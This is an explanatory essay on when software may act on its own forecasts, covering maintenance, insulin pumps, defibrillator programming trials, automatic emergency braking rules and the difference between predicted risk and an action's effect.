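# From predictive to prescriptive AI: systems that act on their own forecasts, and when that is safe

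## Forecast, recommendation and automatic action

Predictive AI estimates what will happen. Prescriptive AI recommends what to do about it, and some systems go further and act without human approval. Factories use such systems to maintain machines, people with diabetes use them to manage their insulin, and data centres use them to run cooling and move computing work around. All of these systems can share the same sensors and statistical model, so a product description can easily obscure whether a system forecasts, recommends or acts. The difference matters when a forecast is wrong, because an error shown on a screen wastes a few minutes of someone's time, but one that controls an insulin pump changes how much insulin a person receives.

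Two examples illustrate the terms. One is a factory pump whose bearing is wearing out. Sensors on the housing record temperature and vibration, which grows as the bearing degrades. The other is a person with diabetes whose glucose is rising after a meal. A sensor under the skin reads glucose every few minutes, and a pump worn on the body can deliver insulin, the hormone that lowers glucose.

### The terms

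A forecast is an estimate of what will happen, usually the probability of an event within a stated time. For example, a bearing might have a 30% chance of seizing in the next 14 days, or a patient's glucose a 70% chance of exceeding 180 mg/dl within the hour. The time window is necessary because every bearing eventually fails.

A prescription is a recommended action computed from a forecast, the available options and their costs. IBM's *What is prescriptive maintenance?*, a vendor's explainer, lists some options for a bearing that will probably fail soon: replace it within a set period, run the machine more slowly, add lubricant, or do the work during a scheduled shutdown. The best choice depends on things a vibration sensor doesn't measure, such as the cost of an hour's lost production. Two factories with the same forecast can therefore get different prescriptions that are both right. For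 the person with diabetes, the options are insulin doses of various sizes, including none.

An automatic intervention is an action that software carries out without a person approving that particular action. If a maintenance manager approved a reordering rule last spring, an order placed under that rule tonight is still an automatic intervention if nobody approves that order. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human-factors standard, defines automation more broadly, as any device or system independently doing something that people used to do. A model that reads vibration charts is automation by that definition, but it makes an automatic intervention only when it takes a step such as slowing the pump or buying a part without anyone approving that step.

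The definition applies to single actions, not whole products. *Closed-loop therapy*, a review of insulin systems, describes approved devices that adjust insulin every 5 to 10 minutes from live glucose readings. All of them are "hybrid", meaning that the user still has to tell the device about meals, so the same pump delivers some insulin automatically and some only after the user reports a meal. In the factory, software that buys a bearing automatically still needs a technician to fit it.

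Automatic action does not require a forecast. *Digital Health in Diabetes Care* describes two earlier pump features that stop insulin without asking the user. Low-glucose suspend does this when the sensor reading is already low, and predictive low-glucose suspend does it when the algorithm forecasts a low. Using a forecast allows the pump to prevent a low, but it also introduces the risk of stopping insulin when no low was coming.

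### Open and closed loops

In a closed loop, the system acts on a process, measures the result and uses the measurement to choose its next action. An insulin pump does this when it gives a dose, reads the glucose again and adjusts the next dose. In an open loop, the system's output does not by itself change the process it measures, as when a phone app forecasts high glucose but leaves the user to decide the dose.

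Control engineers often mean something slightly different by "open loop". Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of a control textbook, applies the term to a controller that computes its action without measuring the output it is meant to control. The chapter's example is a cruise control that sets the throttle for 65 mph by a fixed formula and ignores the speedometer. On a 1% uphill grade, the car slows to 60 mph. When the speedometer reading is fed back to the controller, the car slows by about 0.05 mph on the same hill in the chapter's simplified model.

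That open-loop cruise control acts constantly without measuring anything, while most forecasting systems measure constantly and leave people to act. *Business Automation and Its Effect on the Labor Force* (Edward Uechi, 2023) uses "open loop" for industrial systems of the second kind, in which the equipment indicates a change and a human operator reacts. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to Karl Åström and Richard Murray's control textbook, calls systems closed loop if they connect in a cycle and open loop if something breaks the cycle. This definition covers both usages, because the break can be a missing measurement or a missing action.

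### How "prescriptive" came to mean so many things

The terms "predictive" and "prescriptive" come from business software. *The Analytics Journey*, a 2010 INFORMS article by IBM staff, divided data analysis into three levels. Descriptive analytics covers what has happened, predictive analytics covers what could happen next, and prescriptive analytics covers the best response given limited resources. "Prescriptive" meant mathematical optimisation, in which software searches for the best combination of decisions that satisfies the constraints. Scheduling was a typical use. According to the article, optimisation was too computationally demanding for high-volume transactions, whereas a pump can now pick a new dose every five minutes.

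The maintenance industry adopted the word "prescriptive" a few years later. DirectIndustry's *What is the Future for Predictive Maintenance?* credits Dan Miklovic of the research firm LNS Research, who in 2016 proposed systems that would forecast the need for maintenance and also compare "what-if" alternatives. Vendors then adopted the term, and its meaning broadened.

Tractian's *Prescriptive Maintenance*, a sensor vendor's glossary entry, ranks prescriptive maintenance as the highest level on a scale that also includes a "diagnostic" level. It describes a draft work order to replace the left-side motor bearing within 14 days, with the part number, two hours of labour and a suggested slot, which a planner then reviews and approves. The "prescriptive agents" in *Prescriptive Agents based on RAG for Automated Maintenance (PARAM)* (2025) also produce recommendations for maintenance staff, despite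 the word "automated" in the title. IBM's explainer describes more automation, noting that maintenance software can be set to create work orders and order replacement parts. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) describes the most automated case, in which Microsoft's Dynamics 365 Field Service goes from detecting a fault to dispatching a technician without human approval. That description covers how the product can work, but it is not evidence of how many customers run it that way or whether they benefit.

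A factory that buys "prescriptive maintenance" might get a system that lists recommended repairs, or one that automatically sends a technician. The buyer learns more by asking which actions the system takes without human input than by relying on the label.

### Hard cases

A conventional thermostat is a closed loop without a forecast. It turns the furnace on when the room is a little too cold and off when it is a little too warm, responding only to the current temperature. The Pearson chapter compares this kind of control to driving in thick fog, with only the road immediately in front of the car visible. Newer thermostats that learn when people usually come home add a forecast to the same loop.

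A sepsis alert is a forecast. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hospital software can estimate each patient's risk of it and notify a nurse when the risk is high. The loop is open because nothing happens to the patient until someone on the ward acts. Adding "consider antibiotics" to every alert would not make it a prescription in the sense used here, because fixed text is not computed from the options and costs for that patient. Courts may draw the line elsewhere. In the *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can already be an automated decision.

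The drafted work order is a prescription. If the planner is on holiday, the order sits in the queue and the bearing keeps wearing. But if the software also reserves the last spare bearing in the store when it writes the draft, that reservation is an automatic intervention and may leave none for another pump.

Now suppose the software sends the order unless someone objects within an hour. This is an automatic intervention, even though it feels close to asking permission. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person whose approval is needed before any output takes effect from a person with a veto, who can redirect a process that otherwise runs. Approval and a timed veto are neighbouring steps on a widely used scale of automation levels, but Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between them. An order generated at 3 a.m. waits for the morning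 shift under an approval rule, but under a veto rule it goes out by 4 a.m. if nobody objects.

A recommendation that staff always follow is the hardest case to classify. Baum and Laux treat a mandatory sign-off as a gate however routine it becomes, and by the definitions above this is still a prescription in an open loop. But the pump gets its new bearing every time the model recommends one, and the maintenance records look the same as if the software had placed the order. Staff can still refuse, but automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without checking it, makes refusal less likely. Baum and Laux accept that a person in the right causal position also needs the information, capacity and authority to use it. An alert supervisor who can veto automatic actions could well be a better safeguard than a bored planner who has to approve each one.

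### Why let software act at all

Most organisations still require a person to approve an AI system's actions. Almost all the interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that this is the current default, and many expected a shift towards supervision as confidence grows. TechTarget's *AI operating models*, a trade-press guide for data centres, recommends approval for irreversible actions, such as shutting down a rack of servers, and supervision for reversible ones, such as moving workloads.

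There are serious reasons to let systems act automatically, and the clearest is speed. An insulin system that adjusts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, more than anyone will approve one by one. Emergency braking in a car, an example Baum and Laux use, happens too fast for a person even to veto it. People can influence it only beforehand, by setting how sensitive the brakes should be.

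Automatic action can help when people are asleep and cannot approve each step. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven randomised trials of Control-IQ, a hybrid closed-loop insulin system. Users spent 11.75 percentage points more of the day, or almost three hours, with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dl than people on standard therapy, and the effect was similar by day and by night. Time spent with low glucose during the day did not fall significantly. The trials compared the whole system with standard care, so they do not isolate the benefit of acting without approval, though the night-time improvement seems hard to achieve if someone must approve each adjustment. Diabetes medicine has largely accepted automated insulin delivery. The American Diabetes Association dropped certain treatment requirements for starting it from its 2026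 standards of care, and Close Concerns' *ADA publishes 2026 Standards of Care* reports that the standards name it the preferred delivery system for everyone with type 1 diabetes.

Software also applies the same rule late on a Friday as on a Monday morning. The Pearson chapter repeats a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a temperature reading below 300 degrees and did so by holding the thermometer under the cold tap. It concludes that automatic control is sometimes better than manual. But automatic control can also fail repeatedly. One of the chapter's authors installed new ovens against the wall behind his thermostat, and because they warm it, his study is freezing on cold days whenever dinner is cooking. In a fleet of pumps running the same model, such an error would be repeated in every pump.

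The last reason is volume. Suppose a plant monitors 2,000 machines and each raises one alert a week. That makes about 286 alerts a day, and at ten minutes each, reviewing them would take six people a full shift. A plant with two planners will end up ignoring most of the alerts or approving them unread, and either way the approval step protects nothing. The plant could automate the response, or it could raise fewer and better alerts, which is often cheaper to try first.

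### The argument in six premises

These are reasons to want automatic action, and they do not show that it is safe. The argument for safety needs more. The version here is a reconstruction and not any one author's statement. It holds that a system may act on its own forecasts if:

1. The forecast is good enough that acting costs less than waiting.
2. The action improves the outcome.
3. Both remain true once the system is acting.
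4. Its repeated actions keep the process stable.
5. The harm from any error is bounded.
6. A person can notice and correct what the limits miss.

Premise 1 depends on how serious errors are as well as how often they happen. Premise 2 is separate, because a model could identify every failing bearing in a plant where the standard response is to add grease, which does nothing for a cracked bearing. Lo and Pachamanova (2023) argue in *From Meaningful Data Science to Impactful Decisions* that every prescriptive formulation assumes a causal link from decision to outcome, and they find that many methods in use never examine that link. Both premises matter just as much when a person approves each action.

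Premise 3 is included because acting on a forecast changes the evidence available for checking it. Once the plant replaces every bearing that the model flags, nobody can find out which ones would have lasted another year.

Premise 4 concerns feedback loops, which can make a system unstable. The Pearson chapter gives the example of a public-address amplifier that squeals when turned up too far, because the microphone picks up sound from the speakers and feeds it back through the amplifier. Feedback is more dangerous in insulin dosing. Insulin takes time to work, so a controller that gives a dose after one high glucose reading and another after the next can push glucose far too low an hour or two later.

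Premises 5 and 6 are needed in case the others fail. A cap on the hourly dose limits the harm one bad forecast can do, but someone still has to notice if the dose is wrong every hour without exceeding the cap.

Some of the premises can partly substitute for one another. Emergency braking leaves no time for a person to step in, so safety depends almost entirely on limits set in advance. An inexpensive, reversible action, such as slowing the pump by 5% for an afternoon, needs only a mediocre forecast. Nothing can substitute for Premise 2, because tight limits and an attentive supervisor can make an ineffective action safer but can't make it useful.

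## When a forecast justifies an action

The first premise is that the forecast is good enough that acting on it should lead to smaller losses than waiting. The action threshold is the forecast probability above which acting is better than waiting. It depends on the losses from the action, the losses from the event and how often the action works, none of which the forecasting model provides.

### The action threshold

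For the factory pump with the worn bearing, let p be the forecast probability that the bearing seizes within 14 days, C the cost of replacing it now, and L the cost of a seizure. Let e be the probability that replacement prevents a seizure that would otherwise have happened.

If the plant waits, its expected loss is pL. If it acts, it pays C for certain, and it still loses L whenever the bearing was going to seize and the replacement didn't help. Its expected loss is then C + p(1 − e)L. Acting is cheaper when

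C + p(1 − e)L < pL,

which simplifies to

p > C/(eL).

Suppose replacing a pump bearing costs $20,000 including lost production, a seizure costs $60,000, and replacement prevents nine seizures in ten. If the bearing would otherwise seize, replacing it avoids an average loss of $54,000, so replacement is justified when the forecast probability of a seizure is above 20,000/54,000, or 37%. At a forecast of 50%, replacing the bearing saves $7,000 on average. At 20%, it loses $9,200. If replacement cost more than $54,000, the threshold would be above 100% and no forecast could justify it. The nine-in-ten figure has to come from comparing pumps that got the replacement with similar pumps that didn't.

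Computer scientists study the same calculation as cost-sensitive classification. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) puts the costs in a table with a row for each decision and a column for each outcome, and chooses the row with the lowest expected cost. This can justify acting on a possibility that is unlikely. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. The bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because that annoys the customer. If it approves the payment, it earns 2% of the amount when the payment is legitimate and loses the full amount when it is fraudulent. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 23%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%.

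Elkan also warns against a common mistake in filling in the table, entering zero for every correct decision. The table for a well-known set of German credit data does this. It lists a cost of 0 for refusing a customer who would have defaulted and 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid, although the bank's cash position is the same in both cases. For the pump, the equivalent mistake is to leave out the $20,000 cost of a replacement when the bearing really was failing. With zeros for both correct decisions, the threshold becomes C/(C + L), or 25% instead of 37%.

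### Why accuracy cannot set the threshold

Standard learning methods are designed to make as few mistakes as possible. Elkan points out that this amounts to using a 50% threshold, which makes sense only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Software often uses 50% by default. The documentation for scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, gives 50% as the default but describes it as most likely not the best choice for the task (*Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*).

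Accuracy is especially misleading when the event is rare. If 2% of pumps are about to fail, software that never raises an alarm is correct for 98% of pumps. A detector that finds most of the failing pumps but raises some false alarms can easily be less accurate than that. Whether the plant should prefer the detector depends on how much a missed failure costs compared with a false alarm.

### A worked example with 1,000 pumps

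A plant has 1,000 pumps, and 20 of them will fail soon if nobody intervenes. Its detector catches 90% of the failing pumps, which is 18, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, which is 49. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27%, are correct. Most alarms come from healthy pumps, even though the detector flags only 5% of them, because healthy pumps outnumber failing ones by 49 to 1. The detector's overall accuracy is 94.9%, lower than the 98% it would have if it never raised an alarm.

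With the costs above, 27% is well short of the 37% threshold. It does clear the mistaken threshold of 25%, so a plant that filled in its table carelessly would replace the bearings. Replacing 67 bearings costs $1.34 million, but it prevents about 16 of the 18 failures and saves only $972,000. The plant ends up $368,000 worse off than if it had ignored every alarm.

Now suppose a technician inspects each flagged pump first, at $300 a time, and rules out four-fifths of the false alarms and none of the true ones. The inspections cost $20,100. About 28 pumps then get new bearings, at a combined cost of $556,000, which brings total spending to about $576,000. The saving is still $972,000, so the plant comes out about $396,000 ahead. Of the pumps that get new bearings, 65% really are failing.

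The plant could also make the detector stricter and skip the technician's check. Suppose the stricter setting catches only 60% of failing pumps but wrongly flags only 0.5% of healthy ones. The plant would then get 12 true alarms and about 5 false ones, and acting on all of them would leave it about $310,000 ahead.

| What the plant does | Spending on checks and repairs | Cost of failures that still happen | Total |
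|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every alarm | $0 | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Replaces every flagged bearing | $1,340,000 | $228,000 | $1,568,000 |
| Inspects first, then replaces | $576,100 | $228,000 | $804,100 |
| Uses the stricter setting, no inspection | $338,000 | $552,000 | $890,000 |

The same detector at the same setting saves money with a human check and loses money without one. The check helps because the plant spends $300 to learn more before deciding whether to spend $20,000. A second sensor that was equally good at spotting false alarms would help as much, so the example is a better argument for checking before an expensive action than for having a person do the checking.

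The assumption that the technician never dismisses a true alarm is generous. Each dismissed true alarm costs the plant $34,000, but the technician could dismiss 11 of the 18 and the plant would still do slightly better than with no detector.

The cost of the action matters just as much. If a replacement cost $5,000, the threshold would be about 9%, and automatic replacement on every alarm would be well worth the cost.

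### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats C as a known price, but actions can also do damage. Suppose one bearing replacement in 20 introduces a new fault that seizes the pump. This risk adds $3,000 to the expected cost of each job and raises the threshold from 37% to 43%. In medicine, harm from the action can be the largest part of C.

A bigger omission is that the formula compares acting now with never acting, when the plant can usually check again tomorrow. For a pump with a 40% forecast, just above the threshold, replacing the bearing today saves $1,600 on average. Suppose tomorrow's reading will show for certain whether the bearing is failing, and 5% of failing bearings seize before then. Waiting a day, and replacing the bearing only if the reading is bad, saves about $12,900 on average. In this example, acting today is better only if at least 88% of failing bearings would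 seize before the next reading.

Waiting is most valuable when nobody can undo the action. An operator can speed a slowed pump up again but can't recover a scrapped one, and nobody can take a large dose of insulin back out of the body, though sugar can counter it. An irreversible action therefore needs a higher probability than C/(eL), because acting now gives up the chance to decide with better information. A reversible action can preserve that chance, as when the plant runs a suspect pump slowly until the next reading arrives.

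The calculation also assumes that the forecast is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 40% of the pumps given a 40% chance of failing do fail. Many models give forecasts that are not calibrated. Elkan notes that the naive Bayesian classifier, a simple and common model, gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1, although it usually ranks cases in the right order. He suggests testing different thresholds for such a model on data to find one that works.

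The way a model is trained can also distort its probabilities. When failures are rare, engineers often train on a more even mix of failed and healthy machines. If they trained the example detector on equal numbers of each and didn't correct for it, an alarm that is right 27% of the time would carry a stated probability of about 95%. Software that compared this number with the 37% threshold would replace every flagged bearing and lose $368,000. Probabilities can also be wrong when a model is moved to a plant with a different failure rate. In a newer plant where only 5 pumps in 1,000 are about to fail, the same detector's alarms would be right about 8% of the time instead of 27%. Elkan gives a formula that corrects for such changes, assuming that failing pumps produce the same readings in both places and that healthy pumps do too.

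C and L may also fall on different people. The bank's table omits the harm a refusal does to an honest borrower, so the best threshold for the bank may be bad for borrowers and for everyone overall. In a factory, if the maintenance department pays for repairs and the production department pays for stoppages, the two will want different thresholds even if they use the same formula.

Averages also don't show what happens when many errors happen at once. Forty-nine needless replacements spread over a year are a nuisance. If a faulty sensor update triggers all of them on one night and software takes 49 pumps out of service at once, the plant may have to stop, which would cost far more than 49 times $20,000. A technician working through the same list would probably get suspicious after finding three healthy bearings.

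### Defibrillators that wait longer

A randomised medical trial has tested how readily a device should act. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heartbeat from inside the chest and can stop a dangerous rhythm with an electric shock. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's lower chambers quiver without pumping properly, and the patient will usually die without treatment. Ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the same chambers, varies much more and sometimes stops by itself. Fast rhythms that start in the upper chambers can be hard for the device to distinguish from ventricular ones, and a shock for an upper-chamber rhythm is called "inappropriate".

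ICDs of this kind follow fixed rules and don't compute a probability. According to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, the first condition for treatment is a heart rate that stays above a programmed limit for a programmed time. Together, these two settings serve as an action threshold. A doctor who raises the limit or lengthens the time makes the device less likely to deliver treatment.

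Doctors originally set ICDs to act fast because they believed any delay risked sudden death, but acting too soon is also a serious error. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* explains that a patient may faint and be injured if the device waits too long, and that a device that acts too soon may give a painful shock for a rhythm that would have ended on its own. The shock can itself set off a dangerous rhythm.

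The MADIT-RIT trial, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 2012, compared three ways of setting the devices. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* describes its design. The researchers randomly assigned 1,500 patients with ICDs to one of three groups:

- Conventional: the device began treatment after 2.5 seconds at 170 to 199 beats per minute, and after 1 second at 200 or more.
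- High-rate: the device gave no treatment below 200 beats per minute, and waited 2.5 seconds at or above it.
- Delayed: the device waited 60 seconds at 170 to 199 beats per minute, 12 seconds at 200 to 249, and 2.5 seconds at anything faster.

Treatment here includes both shocks and antitachycardia pacing, a burst of small, rapid pulses that can interrupt a fast rhythm without a shock.

*Optimal Strategies* reports that patients in the high-rate group had inappropriate treatment at about a fifth of the rate of patients with conventional settings (hazard ratio 0.21) and died from any cause at less than half the rate (hazard ratio 0.45). Delayed treatment also sharply reduced inappropriate treatment, but its smaller reduction in deaths was not statistically significant. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* reports that patients whose devices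 ignored slower rhythms did not faint significantly more often.

The result is strong evidence that a device can save lives by acting less readily, but it does not show why. One explanation is that shocks damage the heart. *Optimal Timing* cites an analysis of an earlier trial, MADIT II, in which inappropriate shocks were associated with a doubled risk of death. This evidence is weaker, because sicker hearts may both trigger more shocks and fail sooner. Another explanation is that waiting itself helps, because many episodes of ventricular tachycardia end on their own and a few more seconds give the device several more heartbeats of evidence before it acts.

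*Inappropriate ICD Shocks in Pediatric and Congenital Heart Disease Patients* describes an earlier study, PREPARE, which gave 700 patients less aggressive ICD settings and compared them with patients from two previous trials. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* reports that 9% of the PREPARE patients received shocks in the first year, compared with 17% of the comparison patients. PREPARE did not randomise its patients, so differences between the groups might account for some of that gap. ADVANCE III randomised patients to a rule that needed 18 fast beats out of 24 or one that needed 30 out of 40. The longer rule reduced inappropriate shocks without causing more fainting.

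*Wearing Protection* also points out that when an ICD stops a ventricular tachycardia, its log shows a successful treatment but not whether the patient would have died without the shock. An ICD with aggressive settings will therefore record more successes than one that waits longer before treating, including some unnecessary shocks. Similarly, a record that a bearing was replaced doesn't show whether it would have failed.

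Programming advice changed after the MADIT-RIT trial. *Cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator in non‐ischemic and ischemic patients*, a Japanese registry study, reports that doctors had generally set the zone for the most dangerous rhythms to start at 185 to 200 beats per minute, and a second zone for slower ones at 150 to 170. After the trial, the recommended starting points were 200 to 250 for the first zone and at least 170 for the second, where the device should wait 60 seconds or only monitor. *Outcomes Following Standardized* points out that far more people carry devices that doctors implanted and programmed before this evidence than receive new ones each year. Those older devices can keep acting on the old thresholds until someone changes them.

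### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when sensors detect an imminent collision, which leaves little time to wait. If the system misses a pedestrian, the car may kill them. If it brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there, which is often called phantom braking, the car behind may run into it.

The US standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, covers both failing to brake and braking needlessly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted it in May 2024 for new cars and light trucks. In track tests, a vehicle must avoid touching the vehicle ahead at up to 100 km/h and a pedestrian dummy at lower speeds. NHTSA estimates that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

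The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* sets out two tests for false activation, both at 80 km/h in daylight. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches, which a sensor can mistake for an obstacle. In the other, it drives between two stationary dummy cars 4.5 metres apart. The system fails if it adds 0.25 g or more of deceleration, about 9 km/h every second, to any braking by the driver. A system can therefore brake gently for the steel plate and still pass.

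Two tests cover very few of the situations a car encounters on the road. The test track must be dry and have no bridges or overhead signs across it. Replying to carmakers' objections in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), NHTSA concedes that the two tests are not comprehensive but says they represent the most common scenarios. For other situations, NHTSA relies on defect investigations and recalls, so some phantom braking will happen on public roads before anyone corrects it.

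Carmakers say the standard will cause more phantom braking. Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024) lists Honda, Nissan, Stellantis, Volkswagen and the supplier Bosch among the objectors. According to NHTSA's summary, Toyota argued that to stop without contact from a higher speed, a car must start braking earlier, when it is less clear what the driver ahead is going to do. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, added that in one pedestrian test the car must react within 0.35 seconds, faster than a driver following behind could.

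Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h in the tests. NHTSA refused. It had estimates of the harm from braking too little, but not of the harm from phantom braking. It calculated that allowing low-speed contact with pedestrians would lead to an additional 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, 3 serious injuries and one death each year. It said it had too little data to estimate how often phantom braking happens, and assumed that the new standard would not change the rate.

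The assumption may be wrong, but NHTSA reasonably replies that it estimates the rule's benefits at 17 to 21 times its costs, so phantom braking would have to become much more harmful to reverse the overall result. The carmakers offered no data showing that it would. But a favourable total shows little about who bears the harm. The driver behind gets little of the benefit and much of the risk, and didn't choose the system. The car's owner also has limited control, because the standard bars manufacturers from fitting a general off switch, except in police vehicles and for certain modes such as towing.

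There are few recent figures on phantom braking. *NHTSA*, an article in the US trucking magazine Land Line, reports 18 complaints in NHTSA's investigation of Freightliner trucks, which began in May 2023 and is still open. Some of those trucks came to a complete stop in a traffic lane. Truckers have also told regulators that an overpass's shadow or guardrails on a curve set off the brakes. FMVSS 127 does not cover heavy trucks. Calculating a rate from the 18 complaints would require knowing how many trucks were on the road, how far they drove and how many drivers never complained.

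Most new cars already have some form of automatic braking. Twenty manufacturers have met a voluntary pledge to fit it to at least 95% of their light vehicles, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund. The pledge is much weaker than the standard, because a system can qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in a single low-speed test.

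The stricter requirements may come later than planned. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 date stands for now, although the headline of NHTSA's press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, presents the change as final. A court challenge by the Alliance has been on hold since February 2025. NHTSA says the technology has not progressed as fast as it expected, and that 2025 models still struggle to avoid contact at high speed and in low light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users. NHTSA is also asking the public and the industry for data on false braking, which it needs to quantify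 the harm from acting on a wrong forecast.

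## Whether the action improves the outcome

The second premise is that the action improves the outcome. A model's accuracy is no evidence for this, because patients given a drug that doesn't work will still die at the rate the model forecast.

### Risk and effect

The risk of an event is the probability that it will happen. The effect of an action is the difference the action makes to that probability, for cases with the same features:

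effect = P(event with the action) − P(event without the action)

The features are whatever the system knows about a case, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. When the event is a bad one, a useful action has a negative effect. Suppose a drug has these effects in two groups of patients:

| | Risk of death without the drug | Risk of death with the drug | Effect | Deaths prevented per 100 treated |
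|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 38% | −2 points | 2 |
| Group B | 10% | 4% | −6 points | 6 |

If the hospital has enough of the drug for 100 people and ranks patients by risk, it will give all of the drug to group A and save two lives, when giving it to group B would save six. The drug could save fewer people in group A if their disease is too advanced for it to do much.

Ranking by risk works when an action removes the same share of the risk from everyone. A drug that cut every patient's risk by a quarter would prevent 10 deaths per 100 in group A and 2.5 in group B. A plant makes this assumption when it applies the action threshold, p > C/(eL), with the same e for every pump, where e is the probability that a new bearing prevents a seizure. Without that assumption, the plant should replace a bearing when the reduction in the probability of a seizure, times the cost of a seizure,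 exceeds the cost of the job.

The assumption that people at higher risk benefit more from help seems roughly right on average but often wrong for individuals. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) reanalysed five randomised trials of cash grants for very poor families in India, job training, liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and small kindergarten classes in Tennessee. In most of them, people at higher risk of a bad outcome benefited more on average, but the benefit varied widely in ways that risk did not explain. Choosing people by estimated effect did much better than choosing them by risk, provided the estimates were accurate. However, Sharma and Wilder got such accurate estimates by letting their model see part of the outcomes in advance, which no real system can do.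 In most of the trials, the data collected were not good enough to show who would benefit most.

*The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) reports a larger gap, from a reanalysis of SPRINT, a randomised trial of intensive blood pressure treatment. Intensive treatment lowered the risk of cardiovascular disease by 1.65 percentage points among people with a systolic pressure of at least 130, the conventional high-risk group, and by 9.36 points among people a model predicted would benefit. Inoue co-wrote the reanalysis and advocates the method. A group chosen for its estimated benefit can include people whose estimates are high by chance, so the true gap may well be smaller.

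### Umbrellas and rain dances

Some decisions can be made without estimating how the action affects the outcome. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares a person who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella with one who faces a drought and wonders whether to invest in a rain dance. An umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so its owner needs only a rain forecast. The rain dance is worth paying for only if it causes rain, which a weather forecast can't establish.

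They put the distinction into a formula. Write a for the action, Y for the outcome and π for the payoff. The value of doing slightly more of the action is then

dπ/da = ∂π/∂a + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂a).

The first term is what the action is worth if the outcome stays the same. For an umbrella, this depends on whether it rains, which is why the forecast matters. The second term is how much the outcome matters multiplied by how much the action changes it. This term is zero for the umbrella, because carrying one doesn't affect the rain. For the rain dance it is the only nonzero term, since Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the dance has no value in itself.

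Ordering a spare bearing is an umbrella decision, because it shortens the stoppage if the old bearing seizes but doesn't make a seizure less likely. Replacing the bearing is closer to a rain dance, because the plant pays for the job to change the outcome, although engineers have good reason to think that replacement, unlike a real rain dance, works. A plant could therefore reasonably let software order parts on a forecast alone, but ask for evidence about repairs before letting it schedule them.

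Antibiotics can help a patient who is deteriorating because of a bacterial infection but do nothing for one whose heart is failing. A model that forecasts deterioration might give both patients the same score. A model that forecasts bacterial infection would be more useful, but the doctor would still need to know how much the antibiotic helps similar patients and how often it harms them.

The main example in *Prediction Policy Problems* is hip and knee replacement. Recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within the year gets the pain of the operation and little of the benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues used the records of 98,090 patients from Medicare, the US public insurance programme, to forecast who would die between 1 and 12 months after surgery. About 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk died in that period, compared with about 4% of all patients. The researchers left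 out deaths in the first month because the surgery may have caused some of them, and including them would have turned the forecast into a question about the surgery's effects.

They also had to assume that the riskiest patients didn't have the most to gain from a new joint. As a check, they found that earlier treatment for joint pain, such as physical therapy and injections, did not vary significantly with the risk of death. They estimate that giving the operations of the riskiest tenth of patients to lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, so someone still has to decide where to set the threshold, even when a forecast is the only thing missing.

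### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to forecast which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the results. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The project also tried a system that produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

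Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But in the hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked well. A system that predicted risk from these records and sent low-risk patients home would have sent patients with asthma home too, withholding the care that made their risk low.

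Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die when they get intensive care and 25% would die at home. A forecast of 5% is then correct for the patients in the records, who got intensive care. If a hospital sends such patients home because of that forecast, 20 more in every 100 will die.

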